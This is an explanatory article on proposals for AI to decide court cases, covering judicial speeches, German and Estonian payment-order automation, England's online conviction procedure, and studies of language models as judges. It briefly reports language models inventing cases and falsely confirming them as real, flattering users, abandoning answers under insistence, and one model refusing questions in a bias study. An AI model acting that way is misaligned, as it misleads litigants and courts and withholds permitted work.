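# AI as a decision-maker in courts: which cases it could decide, disclosure to the parties, and appeal to a human judge

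## The proposal for machine-made court decisions

A machine-made decision is a court ruling in which software determines the outcome and no human decides the case before the ruling takes effect. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls from 2021 to 2026, suggested in June 2023 that machines might at some stage make minor decisions of this kind. As safeguards, the parties would have to know which decisions a machine had made and would always be able to appeal to a human judge. Vos has since become more cautious about the idea, and his successor has issued a policy under which humans decide the outcome of every case.

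### How a civil case runs

Civil courts handle disputes over matters such as unpaid invoices, car accidents and broken contracts, where the usual remedy is money. In England and Wales, a case opens when the claimant files a claim stating what the defendant did and what the claimant wants. The defendant can pay, admit part of the claim or file a defence. If the defendant does nothing, the claimant can ask for judgment by default, and no judge needs to weigh the merits. The court assigns a contested case to a track based on its value and complexity. Most claims of up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, where hearings are short and many people appear without a lawyer. The parties exchange documents and witness statements. If they do not settle, a judge hears them, finds the facts, applies the law and gives judgment with reasons.

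A party who loses in the first court to rule on a case (the court of first instance) may appeal to a more senior judge, usually only with permission. Most civil appeals in England and Wales are reviews, in which the appeal judge considers only whether the first decision was wrong (in law, in fact or in the use of a discretion) or unjust because of a serious procedural or other irregularity. In a rehearing, the judge decides the whole case afresh. Vos promised an appeal to a human judge but did not say whether it would be a review or a rehearing. If it is only a review, a human may never weigh the evidence as a whole in a case that a machine decided.

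### What kind of machine

Much of the debate treats programs that work in very different ways as if they were the same. The oldest kind follows fixed instructions that a programmer writes from the legal rule, such as adding interest to a debt at a set annual rate from the day it fell due. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone who can read the code can trace how the program reached it. The answer can be wrong if the programmer has misread the law or somebody types in false facts. Such a program is of little use for questions such as whether a driver took "reasonable" care, because nobody can write that out as a calculation.

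Some American criminal courts use statistical risk-scoring software when they decide on bail or sentence. The program compares a defendant's age and record with those of earlier defendants and produces a score for the likelihood of another offence. The score is a forecast based on people who resemble the defendant, and a judge still has to decide what should follow from it. If police or courts treated some groups more harshly in the past, the records, and therefore the scores, reflect that treatment.

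A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. It can take in two parties' statements in ordinary English and return something that reads like a judgment. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who succeeded Vos, considers this new and significant. In an April 2026 speech that Tumbridge and Peake quote in *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*, he said that these machines at least appear to understand English. However, their false answers can read as smoothly as true ones. In 2023, Vos gave the cautionary example of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare his submissions and cited six cases that the judge in his case called bogus. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes.

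Any of these programs can either make a decision or assist with one. Vos gives eBay as an example of machine-made decisions that people already live with. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Vos put the number of disputes on its platform at 60 million a year, of which 90% reportedly end without human intervention. A machine-assisted decision is a ruling that a human judge issues after using software for research, summary, drafting or a recommended outcome. Birss gave an early example in 2023, when he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He said at the time that he already knew the answer and took full personal responsibility for the text, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Vos considers the line between making and assisting a decision the hardest problem in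 the field, although these two examples are easy to tell apart.

### The 2023 proposal

Vos put the idea to the Law Society of Scotland on 14 June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He was describing a digital justice system then being built in England and Wales, which would send people with a legal problem to online advice and settlement services first and to an online court only at the end. AI would help users understand the process. Vos said in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2023) that it might also be used at some stage to take some "at first, very minor" decisions, provided the parties were told that AI had made the decision and could appeal to a human judge.

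He thought public confidence would limit machine decisions. People were unlikely ever to accept a machine's ruling on intensely personal matters such as a child's welfare, in his view, but he expected parties to commercial and compensation disputes to gain confidence in machines sooner than many assumed. He compared law with medicine, where software trained on more skin cancers than any doctor had seen was already a useful aid. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for machines in law, because a laboratory can examine the tissue to establish whether a diagnosis was right, and no equivalent test exists for a judgment on whether a builder's delay was reasonable.

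Vos only sketched the proposal, in a few sentences of a speech mostly about lawyers. He did not define a minor decision, say who would pay for the appeal, or require the parties' consent. In his Sir Brian Neill Lecture, he proposed the same two safeguards and explained more frankly why small cases should come first. He said that people with small claims often want a quick and free resolution "without much caring whether the outcome is robust and dependable" (Legal Futures, *Vos: People with small claims want speed more than justice*). That may well be true of many claimants, but it is less obviously true of defendants, who gain little from a quick decision if it wrongly orders them to pay.

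### Delay, cost and access

The strongest practical argument for the proposal is that parties would get decisions sooner. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), Vos discussed damages for personal injury, which judges assess by comparing the injury with awards in earlier cases. He said an AI could do that in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a hearing and a decision "might be more like two years". The two-year figure is a judge's rough estimate for injury claims, not a court statistic, and it should not be applied to small claims, which follow a simpler procedure. Part of the wait in an injury case also goes on medical evidence and negotiation, which a faster decision-maker would not shorten. The saving would be largest where the evidence is complete and the parties are waiting only for a judge.

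Cost matters more when the sum in dispute is small. A person owed £600 may reasonably abandon the claim if pursuing it takes a year and several days off work, and a judge's time can cost the state more than the claim is worth. Vos said in Sydney in August 2026 that litigants may well choose a ruling in minutes "at little or no cost" over a human decision months or years away. He did not estimate the saving, which would have to cover the cost of building, testing and running the system. He also conceded that in most countries nobody has yet built the dedicated models courts would need, or tested them for reliability and bias.

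One argument for machine-made decisions is that they could help the many people who never reach a court. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Vos estimated that about 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, including disputes with utility companies and over eBay purchases. Few of those disputes would justify hiring a lawyer. He argued that younger people see no reason why justice must come from an ageing judge in a dusty courtroom, and would rather have a cheap solution online.

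AI has meanwhile added to the backlog. Vos says that people are bringing more cases because language models help them write their claims. He considers this better access to justice, even though courts then need AI to process the extra work. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has spoken of a "tsunami" of claims, and in November 2026 he said that automated determination of low-value civil disputes might become acceptable, especially where the parties agree. His remarks appear in the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*. A court that ruled almost instantly and almost for free would attract still more claims, including weak ones that it would need to be good at rejecting.

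Political support so far has been for modernising the courts in general. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister Sarah Sackman said the government could not let City law firms work at the cutting edge of AI while courts stayed "stuck in the analogue age". Better case-management software and AI transcription would partly address that complaint without a machine making any decisions.

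### How Vos's position changed

By October 2025 Vos was giving three reasons to hesitate over machine-made decisions, even if people might want them for injury damages. First, a judicial decision is the last resort, so a mistake that remains after an appeal is usually permanent. Second, machines will arguably never reproduce human emotion, empathy and insight well enough. Third, a machine decides from what is known at one moment, so the law might stop developing with human thought, particularly if people can no longer check the machine's decisions.

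The objection about finality is weaker if a real appeal remains, and the objection about empathy carries less weight in a dispute over an invoice than in one over a family. The concern about the law's development can apply even to small claims, whose judgments do not bind other courts, because injury awards draw on earlier injury awards. If machines took over the routine assessments, there would be fewer new human ones, and the software would increasingly rely on old cases or its own decisions.

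New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that Vos, speaking at the Old Bailey in February 2026, said human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives and asked when a person or business should be able to consent to a machine's judgment. Two months later, in Edinburgh, he said economics made it "inevitable" that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. They would do so at first only where the parties agreed, but he expected that agreement to become automatic once people saw how much time and money machines saved. He said citizens should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful debate and new legislation.

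He went further in a lecture in Sydney on 18 August 2026, saying that it was now "an essential element of the rule of law" to resist judgments made by machines without the parties' fully informed consent. He takes this view partly because he doubts that an AI can be the independent and impartial tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. He also thought it quite likely that people would come to accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance" on economic grounds.

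These statements are compatible, since one is about what courts should refuse to impose and the other about what the public will probably tolerate. But Vos's conditions have changed considerably. In 2023 he would have let a machine decide a minor case without the parties' consent, provided they knew and could appeal. In 2026 he would have let either party refuse. He had also insisted in 2023 that an appeal always be available, but he later treated this as a matter for legislators to debate, asking in Sydney whether a final appeal to a human judge should survive in every case. The phrase "machine-enabled" is also looser than "machine-made" and could cover a judge who signs what the software drafted. All of this is one judge's tentative thinking, and published judicial speeches give personal views unless they state otherwise, as Judiciary of Scotland's *Sir Geoffrey Vos delivers Judicial Institute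 Lecture on AI and the Judiciary* (2026) notes.

### Bell's objections

Vos gave the Sydney lecture at the Supreme Court of New South Wales, whose Chief Justice, Andrew Bell, calls his own approach to AI "relatively conservative". Vos listed Bell's concerns, citing Bell's 2026 lecture on company directors' duties. These concerns are therefore about relying on AI in general, and only some bear directly on judging. Several concern the system itself: poor or outdated training data, embedded bias, algorithms that fail, and hallucinations (invented facts or sources). Others concern security and confidentiality. The rest concern how people and language models affect each other: the models produce confident answers but withdraw them when challenged, their answers flatter users, and most users have no idea how the system reached its result.

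A model's readiness to withdraw an answer may be the most awkward item on the list for a court. A judge should change a provisional view in response to a better argument, but not to mere insistence. If a model gives way to insistence, the more persistent litigant gains an advantage unrelated to the merits.

Vos replied that people already tolerate human error and bias and should not hold AI to a different standard. He called the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", arguing that any lawyer or judge who uses false material is to blame, whatever its source, and that a human must check all AI output before using it. This is a persuasive defence of machine-assisted decisions but not of machine-made ones, which by definition take effect before any human checks them. An invented fact in such a ruling would come to light only if the losing party noticed it and appealed, and many people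 would not bother in a dispute over a few hundred pounds.

Other senior judges have drawn the boundary in different places. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, has warned that AI-made decisions could undermine public trust, according to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026). The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) summarises an October 2026 speech in which Menon found the case for AI strongest in gathering information, weaker in analysing it or proposing an outcome, and weakest in composing the reasons. Vos's 2023 proposal drew the line by the size and subject of the dispute, but Menon's test depends on the task, so his approach calls for restraint in using AI to judge even a very small claim.

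### The policy under Vos's successor

Vos announced in January 2026 that he would retire on 31 October (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary*, 2026). By November, Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI* described Birss, who is also the judiciary's lead judge for AI, as Master of the Rolls. Birss uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check them for clarity and consistency, but has hinted that letting it write rulings from scratch would go too far (Law360, *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, 2026).

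Birss's policy takes the same position. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which he issued in October, allows AI to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off and data kept in the United Kingdom. Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that pilots so far have covered tasks such as transcription, redaction, summaries and chronologies. A central steering group controls any further pilots, so a county court with a long backlog could not test a machine judge on its own initiative.

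The statement is judicial policy, not an act of Parliament, and the judiciary keeps it under review. While it remains in force, it excludes even the very minor decisions Vos had in mind in 2023, whether or not the parties agree to them.

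## Court orders already issued automatically

Courts were issuing orders without a judge deciding the merits long before anyone proposed giving the work to a language model. They issue many of these orders in uncontested debt cases, such as default judgments in England and Wales. Some countries have a separate procedure for such cases. In Germany and Estonia, a creditor can apply for a payment order, which tells the debtor to pay. If the debtor objects, the order lapses or the case goes to a judge.

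In Germany, software handles almost the whole procedure, and some courts there began using it in 1982. Normally no human considers the case before the order goes out, so the decision is fully machine-made. The software only follows fixed instructions, and it never has to choose between two accounts of what happened, because the procedure leaves disputed debts to judges.

### The German payment order

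Creditors can use the German procedure (*Mahnverfahren*) to claim a fixed sum in euros, with no upper limit, or they can sue in the ordinary way. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, which despite its title covers the domestic German procedure, a creditor applies by filling in a standard form with a brief statement of the claim and the exact amount. The creditor needs no lawyer and sends no evidence.

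Some claims fall outside the procedure. A builder cannot use it to demand payment that depends on work he still has to do, and a lender cannot use it for consumer credit at an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the base rate. A creditor also cannot use it if the debtor's address is unknown and the court would have to publish the order instead of delivering it. The address rule is important because a debtor who never hears of an order cannot object to it.

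Every German state has set up central courts to process applications for an order for payment automatically. Section 689 of the Code of Civil Procedure permits this, as Šijanski and Barber note in an older account, written when thirteen of the sixteen states used the system. They describe a continuous process in which the computer handles the claim and all further contact with the parties, and staff step in only in exceptional cases. The FIM Portal's *Applying for an order for payment*, an official German service page, gives a processing time of one to three working days, and courts usually finish on the day the application arrives.

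The check covers only the form of the claim. The court rejects an application if the procedure does not allow that type of claim, if the creditor has chosen the wrong court or if the form is defective. It does not examine whether the debtor owes the money, so a correctly completed form will pass even if the debt does not exist. The court must hear the creditor before it refuses an order, but it can grant one without hearing the debtor, who can respond only afterwards.

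Once the court has served (formally delivered) the order, the debtor has two weeks to object. The court encloses a form, but any written objection will do, and the debtor does not have to prove anything. A timely objection prevents the creditor from enforcing the claim through this procedure. The case then goes before a judge only if one of the parties applies for ordinary proceedings. A creditor who expects a dispute can attach that application to their original form. If neither party applies, the claim remains unenforced.

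If the debtor does not object within the two weeks, the creditor can then apply for an enforcement order. The application must state any payments the debtor has made, and the creditor must reduce the claim by that amount. The debtor has two weeks from service of the enforcement order to object to it. The creditor can start collecting before that period ends because, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the order is equivalent to a provisionally enforceable default judgment.

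German courts can also serve payment orders on debtors in other EU countries and in Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Israel. The EU has created its own European order for payment. *Collection of German implementing rules* (Lobach and Reich, 2021) explains that Germany implements it in the eleventh book of the Code of Civil Procedure, which covers judicial cooperation within the EU.

### A claim for €900

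Suppose a garage in Cologne bills a car owner €900 for a repair, but she believes they agreed on €500. The garage applies for a payment order and enters €900 on the form, with a line identifying the repair. The software can check that the garage has filled in the right boxes and applied to the right court. It cannot compare the bill with the quotation, because the garage does not have to send either. The court issues the order and serves it on 1 June.

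The owner puts the letter in a drawer. On 16 June the garage applies for an enforcement order and declares that she has paid nothing. The court issues the order on 18 June and serves it on 22 June. The garage can now begin to enforce the full €900 without waiting to see whether she objects. If she does nothing by 6 July, she will have missed both ordinary chances to object, and nobody will have considered which price the parties agreed on. A judge who heard both sides might have awarded only €500.

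If she had instead written to the court on 10 June to dispute the claim, the garage could not have obtained an enforcement order. It would have had to decide whether the money was worth a lawsuit, where it would have had to prove its case to a judge. A letter that reached the court on 17 June would have been late but still valid, because the court had not yet issued the enforcement order. The court would have treated a letter of 20 June as an objection to the enforcement order itself.

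In this example the owner's silence decides the case, and the software only records it. Courts have a reasonable argument for this. Many people who do not answer a claim presumably owe the money and do not dispute it, and hearing each case would cost a great deal and change very little. But a debtor may also stay silent because she is in hospital, finds court letters frightening, or has already complained to the garage and thinks that is enough. The software cannot distinguish these debtors from those who accept the claim, because its only information is that they did not object.

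A debtor who reads the papers and disagrees is well protected, because she can stop the order with a one-sentence objection before it becomes enforceable, without showing that anyone has made a mistake. Under the appeal that Vos proposed in 2023 for contested cases, she could challenge a machine's ruling only after it had gone against her. The long use of payment orders is therefore better evidence that courts can safely automate undisputed claims than disputed ones.

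Under the existing German procedure, the court does not examine the merits of a claim if the debtor does not respond. A court could, in principle, ask creditors to attach the invoice and the contract, and have a language model flag claims that do not match them. The model would make errors, but silent debtors would get a check that they currently lack. The court would have to weigh that benefit against the extra work for creditors with genuine claims and the false alarms that would send some of those claims to a human.

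### Automatic online conviction in England and Wales

In England and Wales, Parliament has authorised a criminal procedure that also works without a judge, but only if the defendant expressly agrees. It builds on the single justice procedure, which Parliament introduced in 2015. Under the 2015 procedure, as the Ministry of Justice describes it, one magistrate still tries and sentences each adult defendant, but does so from the case papers without a hearing. It covers victimless offences that are minor enough for magistrates' courts to try and that do not carry a prison sentence.

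The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* allows defendants who plead guilty online to be convicted without a magistrate. The prosecutor first serves a written charge and a notice, which must explain how to choose the online option. A defendant who is offered this option can reply electronically, pleading guilty and agreeing to the conviction and the penalty, and that reply itself produces the conviction. The defendant then receives a notice of the penalty and has 28 days to pay, starting from the day the conviction took effect. The conviction has the same legal status as one by a magistrates' court.

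The program has very little to decide in this procedure. The defendant admits guilt, and the Lord Chancellor sets the fine for each offence in regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The prosecutor determines the compensation, up to a maximum in the regulations, and the prosecution costs, for which the Act sets no maximum. Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’* quotes an earlier promise by the ministry that the costs would be a standardised amount. It is somewhat odd that one side in the case works out part of what the other must pay, with no magistrate checking the figure first.

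A defendant who ignores the online offer has not accepted it, so the automatic procedure cannot convict him and a magistrate still has to decide the case. Silence has the opposite effect in a German payment order. The online procedure therefore carries much less danger that people will lose automatically because they never opened the letter. But defendants may still accept without understanding what they are agreeing to, or somebody else may accept for them. The Act treats an electronic reply that purports to come from the defendant as the defendant's own, so a relative who filled in the form could cause a conviction that the defendant would then have to ask a court to set aside.

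The procedure has been law since 7 November 2023, when *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* (2023) brought it into force. But section 16H of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (1980) allows automatic conviction only for offences that the Lord Chancellor has named in further regulations. The government laid a draft of these before Parliament on 4 December 2023 and withdrew it on 23 January 2024, according to the timeline in the UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023). No replacement seems to have followed, which would leave no offences for which courts can use the procedure.

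The withdrawn draft covered three offences: travelling by train without a valid ticket, travelling by tram without one, and fishing with a rod but no licence. A passenger without a ticket on the Manchester trams would have faced an £80 fine and a 40% surcharge, a total of £112 before any compensation or costs. The Ministry of Justice argued in the accompanying *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* that these offences were straightforward and common, and that courts had sentenced enough of them to show what a standard penalty should be. It wanted to free magistrates for more serious cases, and planned a review within two years to consider adding more offences.

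Most respondents to a 2016 government consultation agreed with the principle. A fifth disagreed, and some objected to the lack of judicial involvement or thought that defendants should have their day in court. The ministry replied that the procedure was optional and open only to adults who pleaded guilty and offered no mitigating circumstances. This is a good answer for defendants who know what counts as mitigation, but someone without a lawyer may not realise that a magistrate could take account of a low income or a broken ticket machine, and may accept the standard fine because it is the option shown on the screen.

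Kent Law Society raised the related problem that a standard penalty for fare evasion does not distinguish between a passenger who could not afford a ticket and one who could but chose not to buy it. The ministry replied that the procedure would cover only failure to show a ticket, and not offences that require dishonesty or a deliberate attempt to avoid payment. This reply addresses guilt, since the passenger's reasons are irrelevant to whether he had a ticket, but not the fairness of the penalty, which was at least half of the society's point.

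There was little evidence about how people respond to postal charges when Parliament debated the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021) records an MP complaining in committee that the public had no data on how many people answered one. The MP also cited the charity Transform Justice, which had found that nobody outside government could see how many people completed the form in an online system for motoring convictions, running since 2015, how they pleaded or what penalties they received. The MP was pressing a minister and so was not a neutral source, but if the claim was right, outsiders could not tell whether people used the system because it was convenient or because they had misunderstood their choices.

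The ministry planned to publish figures on the new procedure, including the number of offers, acceptances and defendants who changed their minds during a short cooling-off period. These figures would have been useful, but they would not have identified defendants who accepted by mistake and never learned that they had another option. To find such people, researchers would have to interview defendants after conviction and ask what they had thought they were agreeing to.

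The law is fairly generous to a defendant who regrets accepting. A magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that appears unjust, or replace a penalty if the amount appears unjust. The defendant or the prosecutor can apply, and the court can also act on its own initiative. A single magistrate can grant the request but cannot alone refuse to set aside a conviction. A fuller court must make that decision, after giving the parties a chance to attend and argue. The provision sets no deadline of its own, whereas a German debtor has two weeks to object to an enforcement order.

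This route largely replaces an appeal. Under the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, a person convicted under the procedure cannot use the ordinary right of appeal to the Crown Court, except against a new sentence that magistrates have imposed in place of the automatic penalty. Someone who pleaded guilty by mistake may lose little by this, because the magistrates can directly consider whether the conviction was fair. But the defendant has to recognise that something has gone wrong and ask for help, unless the prosecutor or the court notices first.

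### Estonia's "robot judge"

Discussions of AI judges often cite Estonia as the country that built one. The claim comes from a Wired article of 25 March 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated it, saying that the Ministry of Justice had officially asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a robot judge for small claims. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added, also from Wired, that the system would analyse the documents and decide claims of less than €7,000, and that the parties could appeal to a human judge.

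The project Wired described does not exist, so it cannot serve as evidence about the very similar arrangement Vos suggested four years later. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition for one. The ministry was not developing a robot to replace human judges in small claims or any other court procedure. The law firm Ellex, in *Robot judge*, also found no AI judges in use in Estonia.

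Estonia has a good reason to automate its payment orders. The law firm NJORD, citing the courts' yearbook, reports that creditors filed 45,566 applications in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil matters in the county courts. The county courts had 152 judges in early 2021. If those judges had handled the payment orders, each would have had about 300 extra files a year, most of them probably routine.

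Court officials in a single department of one courthouse do this work instead. When the ministry described the system in February 2022, the software tracked deadlines and the progress of each case, and it produced and sent out all the documents, which nobody had to sign. The court communicated with creditors electronically. The ministry thought the procedure could run autonomously in future because it consists of a few well-defined steps, but at that point this was only a plan.

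Machine learning had a smaller role. The Estonian Ministry of Justice was developing two projects that used it, one to transcribe hearings and the other to remove personal details from published decisions. The ministry did not rule out later using AI to assist judges and officials. In the payment order system, officials still checked debtors' addresses and other contact details partly by hand. That may be the most valuable human work left in the procedure, because a debtor's failure to respond does not show that they have no objection if the court wrote to the wrong address.

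## How well language models decide legal cases

Unlike the German payment order software, a large language model will produce an answer to a disputed case. Since early 2025, researchers have compared such answers with judges' decisions, examiners' marks and ordinary people's views. Where the legal rule is clear, some models have followed it more closely than judges, and their answers usually vary less than those of different judges. They have done much worse at writing full judgments and stating the law from memory. Most of these tests also give the model settled facts, which a court rarely has in a contested case.

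### Putting a case to a model

A model receives a case as a prompt, the text it responds to. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical prompt, with the question of how an American, English or Irish court should decide, followed by the facts and the legal issue, and then each side's argument. The model returns an outcome with reasons.

Suppose the car owner in Cologne had objected to the garage's €900 claim and the case had gone to a model. The prompt would include the invoice, her statement that they had agreed on €500, the garage's reply that she had approved extra work in a phone call, and the relevant provisions of the German Civil Code. The model might answer that the garage has to prove the higher price but has no record of the call, so it can recover only €500.

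A language model's answer can read like a judgment, but the model generates it one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce an order to pay €500 on one run and €900 on another. Researchers reduce the randomness, or run the prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. A court would have to choose a method before it saw any answer, because otherwise an official could rerun the prompt until he liked the result.

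A model may also favor a different party on the same facts depending on whether the prompt asks it to apply the law, reach a just result or predict what a human judge would do.

### Law and sympathy

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point). A judge who followed only the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

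GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, while the professional judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist judge, one who decides strictly by the legal rule, whatever the sympathies or consequences in the case. Law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o.

The contrast with the judges is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because only about eight judges saw each of the case's four versions. *Decision-making* (2017), a blog post summarising the original experiment, also says that weak precedent had no detectable effect on the judges. A judge can give little weight to a weak precedent without disregarding the law.

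Posner and Saran regard the judges' flexibility as a strength. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally or socially bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025). Courts sometimes need that ability, but the war crimes appeal is an odd illustration of it, because a judge who decides a point of law differently for a more likeable defendant has not obviously avoided a bad outcome.

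The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant, according to Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited. The summary suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but an experiment on a single model cannot show that.

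Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary dispute. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), which gave 61 federal judges a fictitious car accident case. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether damages were capped. Some had to apply a fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs, while others had to apply a standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more sympathetic.

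Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. An earlier version of their paper, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021), reports that many of the judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. A shorter account, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), adds that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. Klerman and Spamann found no bias towards the more sympathetic party, but some towards plaintiffs. The two experiments on judges therefore gave different results on sympathy, so it is risky to generalise from the war crimes case about what influences human judges.

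GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in the accident case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, also says that the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

An error here means a departure from the law as the researchers read it. This is a fair test under the fixed rule, because Kansas law governs an accident in Kansas and a judge who applies Nebraska law has made a mistake. Under the standard, someone has to decide which connections with a state matter most, and *Silicon Formalism* acknowledges that a judge who disagrees with the researchers may simply be using the discretion the standard allows. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the models can apply a clear rule, but under the standard it shows only that they agreed with the researchers.

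The comparison calls for caution for two other reasons. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research technical points of this kind, but these judges had 50 minutes with the papers. Klerman and Spamann's work had been public since 2021, so GPT-5's training data may have included the experiment, and perhaps the expected answers.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments using short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness in the particular situation. They collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals (including judges) and three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The humans balanced law against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by what was just.

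This makes the formalism look more like an effect of the instruction than a settled judicial philosophy. It also gives whoever writes the prompt a lot of power, because one sentence about law or justice could change the result in every case where the two conflict. A human judge given the same instruction would probably still try to balance law and justice.

Katz and Zamir found that asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though they remained far more rigid than the humans. Posner and Saran had no success with similar requests to GPT-4o, so the effect may depend on the model or the case.

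### Consistency and bias

Consistency is an advantage in a court because a litigant's result should not depend on which judge is available. One judge's decisions can also shift during the day. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a well-known finding that favourable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and more common again after meal breaks. Hunger does not affect a language model, but its answers can vary for other reasons.

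Katz and Zamir found far less variation among the models' decisions than among the humans'. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found the same in criminal sentencing when it compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. That is sensible when nobody knows the correct sentence, but it means a model scores well if its sentences are close to the judges' average, even if that average is too harsh or too lenient.

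Researchers disagree about how consistent language models are. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that answers converged across model families, settings and prompt wordings, and that people disagreed with each other much more. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examines claims that models can help judges with tasks such as interpreting a term in a contract or statute, and calls the experimental results behind those claims "brittle and frequently arbitrary". It concludes that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. A court would need to test its own model on its own kind of case before relying on the more encouraging finding.

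A consistent model can also have a consistent bias. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked each of 26 models 25 questions about reasonableness, repeating each question 20 times. The questions included how many weeks late a building project may reasonably finish and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave a reasonable amount while the others gave an ideal one.

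The models' answers generally stayed within the range of the human ones, which is impressive given that the concept is hard to define. They also varied less, and sometimes a model gave almost the same number every time where people's views differed. The models' answers tended to favour government and companies more than the human answers did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated.

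If a court used one of these models in disputes between customers and builders, even a slight bias towards companies could matter. Human judges have biases too, but these vary from judge to judge, while a single model would repeat its bias in every case. Patel and colleagues describe these findings as suggestive, and their questions gave no details of any particular dispute. A model might answer differently if told that the builder had warned the customer about the delay.

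More specific tests for bias have had mixed results. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. The models showed less of the halo effect than human participants had in earlier research. In this effect, one attractive quality improves people's opinion of everything else about a person. But the models showed more of the virtuous victim effect, which is the tendency to see people as morally better because somebody has wronged them, so they may not be indifferent to sympathy. The results also differed significantly between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

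### Written judgments and knowledge of the law

Besides choosing between two outcomes, a judge has to find the relevant law and write a judgment that deals with the parties' arguments. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both skills in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, using the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates need at least five years' professional experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts.

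The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on a legal exam. They had used five past exams to tune a system that searched Polish legal texts and gave the models relevant passages. The models did adequately on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, which the official examining committee marked. In their written answers, the models invented material, cited the wrong legal provisions and argued poorly. Karp and colleagues describe a similar gap in Brazil, where models did well on the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but much worse at drafting a legal document.

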